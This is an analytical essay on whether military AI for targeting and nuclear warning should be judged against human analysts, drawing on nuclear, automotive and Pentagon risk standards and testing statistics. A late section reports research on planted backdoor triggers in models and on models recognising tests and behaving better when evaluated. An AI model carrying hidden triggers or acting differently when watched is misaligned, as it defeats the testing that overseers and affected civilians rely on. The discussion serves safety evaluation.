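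Regulators often combine this rule with a maximum risk that applies regardless of cost. Water Power Magazine's *Tolerable loss of life criteria from various organisations* gives a British limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for large industrial plants, and Dutch limits of 1 in 100,000 for existing facilities and 1 in a million for new ones. The Dutch limits matter for the argument about legacy systems because the one for new facilities is ten times stricter. This is sensible, since it is usually cheaper to design safety into a new plant than to add it to an old one. But if the strict limit stops anyone from building the new plant, the old one keeps running at the higher risk. A defender of military AI can fairly raise this problem, provided that the old software really is more dangerous than the new.

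### Safer than a human driver

The test that most directly compares a system with people comes from automated driving. In 2017 an ethics commission set up by the German government proposed that automated vehicles show a "positive risk balance", meaning "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*). The commission was willing to accept technologically unavoidable risk from vehicles that met this test. A University of York page treats the French rule as a related approach.

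Philip Koopman is an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University and William Widen is a law professor at the University of Miami. They agree that a vehicle should pass the test, but they think passing it is far from enough.

Koopman and Widen first object to the baseline. A new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather will look safe compared with the average American driver, who drives a 12-year-old car, sometimes on bad roads, in snow or at dusk, and is occasionally drunk. In Pennsylvania, the type of road alone changes the death rate per mile by a factor of about five. That is as large as the safety margin some people would demand of automated cars. Koopman and Widen cite a survey-based study which found that people might tolerate the cars if they were four to five times as safe as a human driver, and would broadly accept them at a hundred times. Others have argued for deployment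 as soon as the cars are 10% better. If the baseline can be off by a factor of five, a 10% improvement can't be established without correcting for the roads, the weather and the age of the cars.

Military comparisons have the same problem. If analysts get cloudy images, crowded cities and calls in dialect while the model gets clear pictures of open ground, the two error rates come from tasks of unequal difficulty.

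Koopman and Widen also describe a trick, perhaps unintentional, that they call a risk subsidy. Suppose a maker adds automatic emergency braking to its cars, which prevents many crashes, and then adds a computer driver, which causes some. The finished car may still crash less often than the average car on the road, and the maker credits the computer driver. They cite data on early users of one automation feature. The cars were much safer than the national average, but the right comparison was the same car with the feature off, and the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with it on.

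Maven could also have a hidden risk subsidy, if better sensors and older software made up for a language model that made results worse. Testing for this would mean comparing Maven with and without the language model, using the same staff and cases.

Who gets hurt also matters. In a separate essay, *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that all American cars become automated overnight and yearly road deaths fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But every one of the 10,000 is a child on a marked crossing in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. He stresses that he doesn't expect this. He uses the example to argue that total harm can fall while the remaining harm concentrates in a "hot spot", and that few people would call the result safe.

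A defender of the automated cars would reply that the cars saved 30,000 lives and that headlines are a poor guide to policy. Koopman does rely heavily on what the public will accept. For road vehicles, I expect reasonable people to disagree about this case.

 

The objection is stronger in war because the law of war protects civilians as a group. If a system lowered total deaths by sparing soldiers but raised the danger to civilians, it would have a positive balance and could still be unacceptable. Hot spots are also likely. Khlaaf and West note that foundation models perform poorly in languages other than English, especially Arabic, so translation errors would mostly affect speakers of those languages.

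Koopman would replace the single number with several thresholds. He borrows the idea of "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon, who proposed setting a threshold for each thing that matters and accepting any option that meets them all. The thresholds would include doing no more harm than comparable human drivers, putting no identifiable group at more risk than before, and obeying the rules of the road unless the car has a good reason not to. A car that fails one of them is unacceptable however well it does on the rest.

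### Limits for nuclear power

Khlaaf and West prefer the tradition of Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose separation of measuring risk from accepting it they adopt. Starr proposed two numbers for nuclear power. The ceiling was a risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year, and the design target was 1 in 100 million. These look like absolute standards, but he took both from comparisons. The ceiling matched the risks of routine living that people normally accept. The target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards, which implies a natural risk of about one in a million. (The passage that Khlaaf and West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people. That would be 1 in 10 million, so one of the two figures must be a slip, and the comparison with natural hazards suggests that it is the 0.1.)

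The two numbers differ by a factor of 10,000, and Starr's *Risk Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* (1981) explains why. Engineers can only estimate a plant's risk by calculating it from the design, and the calculation may be wrong. If they aim for the low target and their estimate is far off, the plant's actual risk should still be below the ceiling. A later review of proposed reactor criteria by Solomon, Nelson and colleagues (1985) found that the better ones would allow each individual a risk of death between 1 in a million and 1 in 50,000 per reactor year, which lies between Starr's two figures.

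Other nuclear limits originated the same way. *Safety Goals*, a chapter on reactor safety, starts with the rate at which Canadians died in accidents of all kinds in 1997, which was 27.6 per 100,000, or about 3 in 10,000. If a reactor should add only a small amount to that risk, one might divide by 100 and set a limit of about 3 in a million a year. The choice of 100 is a judgment about what "small" means. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also began with a qualitative goal, that nuclear plants should not add significantly to the risks that individuals and society face. By 1986 it had adopted a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation, according to War on the Rocks.

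Starr compared the danger of a new technology with the danger people already accept, and allowed the technology a share of it. He didn't compare a reactor with a badly run coal plant or a tired operator. A vendor who compares a model with a weary analyst is judging it by how bad the alternative is. Unlike Starr's method, this comparison puts no limit on the harm the technology may do if the alternative is bad enough.

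Starr's method also fits war poorly in one respect. He was writing about people who would get electricity from the plant and could argue about it in public, whereas civilians near a target in another country get no benefit from the targeting software and are not consulted. Starr's earlier work suggests that this should make the limit stricter. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or "How Safe is Safe Enough?"*, he found that the public will accept voluntary risks about 1,000 times higher than involuntary ones. Khlaaf and West acknowledge that someone must decide to whom safety is owed, and whether the law of war or human rights law governs the answer, but they leave the question open.

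### The Pentagon's risk matrix

American military engineers already have a standard for grading risk, MIL-STD-882. Revision E is in force, and its latest version, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), incorporates a first set of changes. An Air Force supplement dated 1 May 2026 still refers to it (Department of the Air Force, 2026). The matrix below comes from the original revision E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012). Engineers grade each hazard by the worst harm it could do and by how likely that harm is over the life of an item, then read the risk level from the matrix.

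| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: under about one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

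"Catastrophic" covers a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of $10 million or more. "Critical" covers lesser but still severe harm, such as injuries that hospitalize at least three people. A separate grade, "Eliminated", applies when the hazard no longer exists. Training and warnings cannot qualify a hazard for this grade.

The matrix contains no human baseline. Khlaaf and West are right that it supplies thresholds, but these are less strict than the word suggests. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever risk the responsible official is willing to accept without further mitigation. A system rated High can still be fielded, but the rating determines who must agree. The numbers also have modest origins. In conference slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association, a presenter recalled that a committee chose the one-in-a-million figure. It came from munitions work,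 where it had seemed out of reach.

The standard defines a mishap to include unintentional death, with no exception for civilians near a target. *Civilian Harm Mitigation Response Action Plan & Military-Standard-882E* (Hales, 2023), a conference briefing, discusses the standard's revision alongside the Pentagon's plan to reduce civilian harm. If a targeting aid's errors are likely to contribute to even one unintentional death during its service life, the hazard is Occasional and Catastrophic, and the risk is High. But a staff of analysts without the aid would probably get the same rating. Because the matrix can't distinguish a staff that makes ten fatal errors from one that makes five, a comparison would help an official who has to choose between two High risks see which is lower.

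The standard allows that sort of evidence. Engineers must consider accident data and lessons from legacy and similar systems when they identify hazards, and they must revise their estimates after fielding if experience shows the risk is higher or lower than they thought. The comparison informs the estimate, but the official must still accept the remaining risk.

The standard also bears on the claim that people keep the final decision. It ranks safety measures by effectiveness, with designing out the hazard at the top and procedures and training at the bottom. For Catastrophic and Critical hazards, engineers should avoid relying on procedures and training alone. An instruction that an officer must check each recommendation is a procedure. If it is the only safeguard against a bad recommendation leading to a strike, the design relies on the least effective kind of protection in the Pentagon's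 own ranking.

In 2024 a working group reviewing the standard identified 62 gaps in it, according to a briefing published by NDIA, and the review could lead to a revision F.

### Accidental detonation and accidental launch

The weakness that matters most for nuclear command is that "catastrophic" begins at one death or $10 million in losses, so a fatal truck crash and a nuclear war can fall in the same severity category. Programs may adopt a tailored matrix with formal approval, and nuclear weapons have long had their own numerical risk analysis. A 1957 report from Sandia, the weapons laboratory, built on a 1955 Army study of acceptable risks from accidental detonation. A discussion of the report published by the Federation of American Scientists applies the Sandia criterion to nuclear war as a whole and gets a maximum acceptable risk of about 0.0005% a year, or one war in 200,000 years.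 It puts the actual risk at 100 to perhaps 1,000 times that, or between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 200 a year, but acknowledges that the criterion is open to question.

The proposal in War on the Rocks for a limit on accidental launch borrows from reactor regulation. American regulators once prescribed particular safety features, but later moved towards "performance-based" rules, which set an outcome and leave the method to the operator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives the example of a skydiver, for whom such a rule would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, whether by a ripcord or an automatic device. A launch limit would likewise let each state choose its own mix of AI and older subsystems.

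This would suit both sides in some ways. A legacy warning system would have to meet the same limit as a new one, which answers the complaint that critics test only new systems. But the risk is hard to measure. In a chapter published by Johns Hopkins APL, Hellman notes that a cooling pump either works or has failed, whereas the crises that might lead to nuclear war vary in severity and depend heavily on human behavior. He thinks crude estimates, good to one or two orders of magnitude, are still useful. They can help settle whether deterrence as a whole is tolerably safe. But an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of ten cannot show whether adding a model to the warning chain has doubled the risk of a launch or halved it. To find out, engineers would need to compare the chain with and without the model, piece by piece, on the same simulated warnings.

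### The case against a human yardstick

Khlaaf and West give three reasons for leaving human performance out of their analysis. They first cite precedent, arguing that Starr and other writers on risk did not compare technologies with human error because human labor could not replace a reactor. The second reason is that safety concerns the harm a system causes while performing its task, not how well it performs the task. The third is that AI fails in ways that are "distinctly and unpredictably different" from human failures.

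The precedent is the weakest of these. Starr used no human error rate, but he judged a new technology by the dangers people already lived with, so his work is not evidence that comparison itself is improper. Regulators have also faced technologies that do replace human labor, such as automated vehicles, for which Germany made human driving the minimum standard.

The second reason is better. Suppose an analyst and a model each identify vehicles correctly 90% of the time. The analyst mostly mistakes one kind of military truck for another, while the model sometimes mistakes a bus for a missile launcher. The model is far more dangerous, which is a good argument against using accuracy to measure safety. But the argument doesn't rule out a human baseline, because one can compare the harm each would cause. The test for automated driving already does this by counting crashes and deaths instead of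 grading driving skill.

Testers can compare how often a model and people fail only for the kinds of failure they thought to test for. Failures that nobody predicts are therefore a serious objection to any claim that a model is slightly better than people. Starr had a similar problem because he could not be sure of his estimates, so he left a wide margin. By the same logic, a small measured advantage over analysts justifies little confidence in a model, and a very large one justifies more.

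Khlaaf and West's conclusion is broader than their objection, which is to proposals that would use average human performance as the only threshold. Koopman and Widen also object to such proposals, but they keep the human baseline as a minimum, which seems the better position. Dropping the baseline could even help a vendor. Suppose officials set a limit of one wrong target in 100, and experienced analysts get one in 1,000 wrong. A model that gets one in 200 wrong would meet the limit, although it makes five times as many errors as the people it replaces. Critics of military AI should want a rule that would reject such a model.

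### When a comparison counts

MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's system safety standard, defines a system as the hardware, software, people, data and services needed to perform "a designated function within a stated environment". A model's accuracy score measures only part of such a system, so it is the wrong basis for comparison. The comparison should be between analysts working with their current tools, supervisors and checks, and the staff who would use the model, at their planned number and with the time they would have for each target. If the Army plans to cut an intelligence team from 2,000 people to 20, it has to test a team of 20 using the model.

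The function must also be the same on both sides, which is hard to ensure when AI changes how much work gets done. Koopman argues that road deaths per head of population are a better measure than deaths per mile, because cheap automated cars would encourage more driving. Similarly, if AI leads to more strikes, a lower error rate per target can still mean more errors in total. A comparison of errors per target should therefore come with a comparison of total errors across the campaign. There may be good military reasons to strike more targets, but anyone defending the system on those grounds should have to argue openly that the additional strikes are worth the additional errors.

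The stated environment matters because jamming, smoke, deception and unfamiliar dialects may affect analysts and models quite differently. A result from clean archive images is therefore weak evidence of how they would compare in a city under bombardment. Koopman also warns that a comparison that favored last month's software may not hold after the next update.

Averages also hide the worst cases. Koopman and Widen point out that when every car has the same computer driver, the whole fleet can learn from one mistake, but one faulty update can also cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone can withdraw it. Human drivers rarely all fail at once. A model that serves every combatant command could produce a similar common-cause failure, so a comparison needs to include the largest plausible loss from a single fault as well as the usual number of errors.

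In nuclear warning, nearly all of the risk comes from the worst case. A model might have an excellent average score because it sorts sensor data better than human officers on thousands of quiet days. The model and the officers should therefore be compared on how they handle the rare occasion when the sensors are wrong and the political situation makes an attack believable.

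## What testing can prove about matching or beating a human

To compare a model with a staff of analysts, testers need cases whose right answers they already know. They can show with a few hundred cases that the model is right more often than the analysts, but they need tens of thousands or more to show that it almost never fails, which is what certification usually requires.

### What a clean test proves

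Suppose a system handles n test cases without a failure. It may have been lucky, so engineers ask how high its true failure rate could still be. Let p be the chance of failure on any one case, and assume that p never changes and that one case has no effect on the next. The chance of n successes in a row is then (1 − p)^n. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time, so the limit lies where

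(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3 and p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than 1 in 100 cases.

SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets that limit, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails. Showing that it meets the strict end of the SIL 4 range, one failure in 100,000 demands, takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use.

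According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing of software at SIL 4, but also states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Beating people on average

Now suppose, for illustration, that analysts identify 84% of vehicles correctly and a model identifies 90%. Luck in the choice of cases blurs both scores. The standard formula for the number of cases in each group is

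n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.84 × 0.16 + 0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.84)²

This comes to about 490. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it is real. The middle term is the variation due to chance, and the denominator is the square of the gap. At ten minutes per answer, one person could grade all 980 answers in about four weeks.

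A vendor who ran this test could truthfully advertise that its model beats human analysts. But the model would have failed on about 49 of 490 cases, a thousand times the highest failure rate that SIL 4 allows. A SIL is only a rough yardstick for targeting, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A certifier has to know how often the system fails dangerously, and the vendor's test was too small to measure rare failures.

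Proving that a model matches people is harder than proving that it beats them by a clear margin. If testers test the model and people on 100 cases each and find no significant difference, the model could still be up to about ten points worse. To show that it is no more than two points worse than analysts who score 84%, testers would need about 4,200 cases in each group, even if the model and the analysts are equally good.

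Comparing a system with a human can still be worthwhile. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, are strict about evidence, but they accept that where people are known to fail often, as in some kinds of surgery, a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk. They also observe that military systems often have lower safety requirements than civilian ones, because the sophisticated features that protect a crew from the enemy also make the machine more likely to fail on its own. Defenders of military AI could cite both points.

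Littlewood and Strigini then urge caution about the phrase "no worse than before", because an alarm can miss a real attack or go off when there is none, and a replacement may make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. In a hypothetical test with equal numbers of simulated attacks and false signals, a missile-warning model catches 98% of the attacks and correctly dismisses 94% of the false signals, for an average of 96%. The officers catch 88% and dismiss 99%, for an average of 93.5%. The model has the higher average, but in peacetime every signal is false, and the model would raise six times as many false alarms as the officers.

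### The evidence from driverless cars

Road deaths are the best-documented case of a rare failure with a human baseline. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove they are safe. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

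That is the easiest case, since it assumes no deaths. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving it, which would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If they were 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock point out that even these numbers are optimistic, because they treat the human death rate as fixed and known. In 1994 it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles, and much of the fall since then came from better vehicle design.

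The same arithmetic applies to targeting. The last row of the table uses the formula from *Driving to Safety*, and the others use the methods above.

| Claim | Test cases needed |
|---|---|
| A model that is right 90% of the time beats analysts who are right 84% of the time | 490 each |
| A model is at most five points worse than analysts who score 84% | about 670 each |
| A model is at most two points worse than those analysts | about 4,200 each |
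| A model fails less than once in 10,000 cases (no failures in the test) | about 30,000 |
| A model fails less than once in 10,000 cases (one failure in the test) | about 47,000 |
| A model makes 20% fewer errors than people who fail once in 10,000 cases | about 1.2 million |

Ten years later, Waymo has nearly driven the 275 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* reports that its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Waymo's own analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but the company does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in September 2025, fell, and died after another car hit him. The robotaxi may not have been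 at fault, but the human figure of 1.09 also includes drivers who weren't at fault, so a fair count has to include this death. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Waymo's case is much stronger for common failures, and it does not depend only on the company's own analysis. Researchers at an institute funded by American car insurers compared about 50 million of its driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that they found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. In Austin, however, the robotaxis crashed slightly more often than people did, according to Clubic.

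"Compared to what?" can have a well-supported answer, as it does for Waymo's driverless cars. Waymo has to report its crashes to a federal agency, its mileage is known, and police reports provide crash figures for human drivers. The Pentagon has published no equivalent data for targeting.

### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot establish extreme reliability. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, covers software for aircraft, reactors and the arming of nuclear warheads. A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission, which implies an average of ten billion hours between failures. If engineers tested 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

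Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar result by calculating how much a failure-free run should change an observer's confidence in a program. If the observer starts with no opinion and the program runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is t / (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. Even odds of a billion more hours require either a billion failure-free hours or good reasons to trust the program before the test begins. Engineers usually find such reasons in a simple design or in small changes to a proven one.

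Neural networks offer fewer reasons of this kind. *Off Target* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that considers the Pentagon's urgency about AI appropriate, explains that engineers can trace the explicit rules in conventional software but cannot determine a network's behavior by inspecting its parameters, which may number in the trillions. A certifier therefore knows less before the test and has to rely more on the test itself.

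However, the 1993 results concern failure rates far below one in 10,000. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received only one input a month in service and each test took a tenth of a second, engineers could test it in 16 days, even to a one-in-a-billion standard. A targeting aid could likewise work through 30,000 stored cases in hours or days. Establishing the right answers would take people longer. At ten minutes a case, it would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two to three people. The Pentagon can afford that. A model that failed such a test would probably do so because it makes too many mistakes, so its defenders couldn't blame the length of the test.

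Finding the right test cases is the harder problem. An archive of confirmed targets leaves out the cases analysts never resolved, which are probably the hardest. The archive also comes from past wars. A test set full of Iranian launchers in the desert is a poor guide to Chinese launchers in wooded hills, and China would do its best to disguise them.

Nuclear warning requires extreme reliability but has few realistic test cases. Suppose a model assessed the sensor data once a minute, or about 526,000 times a year. To show that it would raise fewer than one false attack warning in 1,000 years, a tester would need about 1.6 billion trials without a false warning. Enough computers could run them, but nobody has sensor recordings of a real nuclear attack, so the tester would be measuring performance on simulations.

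### Why an update resets the count

Every count so far applies only if the system stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that when programmers repair a fault, they may introduce a new one, and there is no limit to how much worse the new one could be. The programmers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair.

A programmer who edits ten lines of code can often work out which functions depend on them, but retraining a language model may alter parameters throughout the network. The standing instructions that an office puts in front of every query are also, in effect, part of the program. If someone adds "keep answers short", the model may stop mentioning that an image is six months old. Even 30,000 clean trials with the old instructions would not count as trials with the new ones.

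The earlier results still give grounds for optimism, and testers can save effort by running the old and new versions on the same stored cases and studying only those where the answers differ. But developers can fit a model to a fixed set of cases by adjusting it until it passes, so testers also need fresh cases that the developers have never seen. Grading 30,000 fresh cases within Hegseth's 30-day deadline for new models means grading 1,000 a day, which about 21 people could do at ten minutes a case. The work would have to be repeated for each use and each update, but its cost is small compared with the budget for the models.

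Another proposal is to field the system and gather the test evidence while it is in use. In an exchange on a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called RAND's estimate that one of its tests would take 400 years silly. He calculated that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the required 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025) replied in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that RAND had asked whether to allow mass operation in the first place, whereas Jones's 100,000 cars would already have permission. He compared the problem with certifying a new airliner. Most large types turn out to be safe, but the regulator has to decide whether this one is among the few that will kill many passengers before engineers fix the design.

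In targeting, the people who live near the targets bear the risk of this kind of learning. It also produces less information than the number of cases suggests, because a wrong identification counts as a trial only if someone discovers and records it. Improvement also slows over time. Littlewood and Strigini analyzed failure data from the testing of a military-style command-and-control system whose programmers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total running time rose almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Fixes remove the frequent faults first and leave the rare ones, so fielding a flawed system and improving it works better for common errors than for rare, catastrophic ones.

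### More targets, more errors

Reported figures for Maven can be used to estimate how far a larger workload could outweigh better accuracy. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day afterwards. The report gives no error rates, so those used below are the illustrative ones given earlier.

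| | Targets a day | Error rate | Errors a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 16% | 160 |
| After | 5,000 | 10% | 500 |

The new process is more accurate than the old one but makes three times as many errors because it handles more targets. To keep errors at 160 a day, it would have to be right 96.8% of the time. Even a SIL 4 result of one failure in 10,000 targets would mean an error every two days at Maven's rate of 5,000 targets a day. At that rate, the 30,000 trials equal only six days of Maven's work.

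Processing a target doesn't mean striking it, and some errors are missed enemy weapons, which endanger the force's own troops. A defender could add that the other 4,000 targets were there all along, and that analysts also miss a launcher when they never look at it. This is a fair point about missed weapons, but it doesn't apply to civilian buildings, which a target list endangers only if someone puts them on it. A useful comparison would therefore count missed weapons and wrongly listed civilian buildings separately.

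One officer reviewing 5,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 17 seconds for each. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who began as a skeptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

### When reviewers share their mistakes

When no single component is reliable enough, designers usually add independent checks. Draft guidance for British nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, told engineers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, whatever its makers claim. A lower failure rate has to come from separate safeguards, which in targeting are mostly additional reviewers.

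Suppose five people check each target, and each misses 10% of the errors. If they miss them independently, all five miss the same error with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each person's misses are shared, perhaps because all five rely on the same outdated map. Then 1 error in 100 gets past everybody, about 1,000 times as many as before, and adding ten more reviewers with the same map would not help. Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal this common-cause failure, because each still misses 10%.

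Programmers once hoped to get around the limits of testing in the same way, by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli show how much this depends on the versions failing independently. If three versions each failed once in a million runs, at one run a second, the vote would be wrong about once in 100 million hours if their failures were independent, but about once in 280 hours if their failures always coincided. In the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions written from one specification and ran each on a million inputs. Versions failed together so much more often than chance would produce that Knight and Leveson could reject independence with 99% confidence.

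Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others. If one version of a program fails on an input, the input is probably hard, so a second version is more likely to fail on it too, even if different people wrote it independently. The same reasoning applies to language models, because companies train them on much of the same web text. A dialect with little written text, for example, will be hard for all of them. An office that has one vendor's model check another's should therefore not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will miss. Running the same model five times with the same prompt helps even less, because the runs may share almost all of their misses.

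Testers can measure joint failures directly by giving every model the same cases and counting how often all of them fail. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases with no joint failure would show, with 95% confidence, that joint failures occur less than once in 1,000 cases. But Butler and Finelli warn against extrapolating from such results. If two software versions fail together once in ten million hours, a team that tested them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure and could wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently.

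### Failures that an average does not capture

The rule of three assumes that test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet, and an adversary can deliberately break that assumption. Suppose someone has planted a trigger in a model's training data, such as an odd phrase that makes it label any vehicle as civilian, and the phrase turns up by accident in one case in ten million. The chance that 30,000 random trials include it is about 0.3%, so the model would almost certainly pass at SIL 4. If the enemy then painted the phrase on all its trucks, the model would label them all as civilian.

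CNAS recounts that Anthropic researchers deliberately built models with such triggers. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and the hidden behavior persisted through further safety training, including training meant to provoke it. The experiment shows that ordinary testing can miss a planted flaw, but it does not measure how often anyone plants one. *Off Target* concludes that for high-stakes uses, buyers need to know what happened during a model's training as well as how it answers.

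A model can also learn the wrong goal without an enemy's interference. The paper describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of each level, and the agent's results looked perfect. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the right-hand edge. Similarly, a targeting model could learn to recognize the dust around launchers in its training images instead of the launchers themselves. It could then comfortably outperform analysts in dry conditions but fail when rain kept the dust down.

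Some models seem to detect when they are being tested. In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be facing a test, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the network associated with recognizing tests, the model behaved badly more often. If a model behaves better in tests than in service, even a million trials without a failure could overstate its reliability, because the trials don't represent its behavior in service.

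How much this matters in practice is disputed. Critics call many of the test scenarios unrealistic, and CNAS acknowledges that models have so far behaved worse in experiments than in deployment. It also reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic followed some badly behaved models with more capable ones that misbehaved less. Most of the evidence concerns models from 2025 that newer ones have since replaced, so testers would have to repeat the work on the new models to know whether the problem has shrunk.

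### People share mistakes too

Defenders of military AI have a good reply to most of this, which is that human analysts have similar weaknesses. Analysts take the same courses, read the same earlier reports and learn the same doctrine about what an enemy headquarters looks like. They work for the same commander, and a junior analyst may not want to be the only one who objects. This kind of groupthink is a common-cause failure. People also behave better under inspection, and some of them are spies. The 27 programs that failed together were written by people who had made the same mistakes separately. Five perfectly independent human reviewers are therefore an unrealistic standard for judging a flawed model.

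The reply changes the baseline, but a test still needs one. In the panel of five that shares a tenth of its misses, each person misses 10% of errors, but only 1% get past everybody. A single model that replaces the whole panel therefore has to miss no more than 1% to do as well. A vendor who shows that the model beats the average analyst has shown only that it misses less than 10%, which is not enough to show that it matches the team. Only a test can show whether real teams share a tenth of their misses or half of them. If they share half, 5% of errors would get past all five people, and a model that misses 4% would be an improvement.

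The reply is also weaker if every combatant command uses the same model. When a bad course misleads analysts in one service, officers trained elsewhere may still spot the mistake.

The arithmetic also suggests pairing an analyst with a model instead of a second analyst, a use that both sides could accept. If two analysts each miss 10% of errors, and a tenth of those misses have a common cause while the rest are independent, both will miss about 1.8% of the errors. If one of them worked with a model that also misses 10%, but independently of the analyst, the pair would miss about 1%. In the experiments that Littlewood and Strigini cite, different versions of a program failed together less often than a single version failed alone, which supports expecting some gain from such pairing. But the gain depends on the analyst making a judgment before seeing the model's answer. If the analyst accepts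 every answer, the pair misses whatever the model misses.

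## Experiments comparing people and AI on military tasks

Few published experiments have compared soldiers and AI on the same military task. The results are clearest for object recognition, because testers can know what is in each picture. Battle plans are harder to score, and in a simulated nuclear crisis nobody can say which decision was correct.

### Recognizing tanks

The best-known comparison comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Military Times, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Nordot, citing the same Bloomberg report, describes the task as identifying a tank and gives Maven's accuracy in snow as 30%. Khlaaf's interview figures of 30 to 60% probably come from these data.

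The data concern Maven's image recognition, so they do not show how well a language model translates an intercepted call or ranks a list of targets. Military Times does not report how many images the testers used, or whether the errors were mostly missed tanks or trucks mistaken for tanks. It also gives no figure for analysts in bad weather. People see less in snow too, so the gap between analysts and Maven in snow could be wider or narrower than the 24 points in the overall scores.

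The figures are at least two years old. Military Times still relied on them in its 2026 coverage of the war with Iran, which suggests that the Pentagon has released nothing newer. The newest evidence in its article comes from Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company. He said that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front because the enemy camouflages them, but he gave no score for human operators. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites an older report with a higher figure, which put the first algorithm at about 80% accuracy a week after combat trials began. That algorithm only had to sort people, vehicles and types of building, which is easier than picking out a tank, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Maven got worse.

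The 2024 scores are evidence against replacing analysts with Maven's image recognition as it was then. They are weaker evidence against giving it to analysts as an aid, since a detector that misses 40% of tanks may still find some that a tired analyst would miss. Testers could check this in Scarlet Dragon, the exercise series in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven, by recording how many targets a staff finds with and without the software. According to CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition*, the series progresses from basic simulations to live fire at practice targets.

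### Battle plans in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has run the most relevant experiments on planning, a series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In each two-week event, companies write software for one narrow planning job, and military staff try it in a simulated battle. In the second and third events, the task was to produce a "course of action", a plan that matches aircraft, weapons and supporting forces to a set of targets.

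| Event | People | AI tools | Quality of the plans or decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No time published | About seven times faster | No more mistakes than people, according to the Air Force |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Error rates similar to people's; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans valid; 97% for the best tool |

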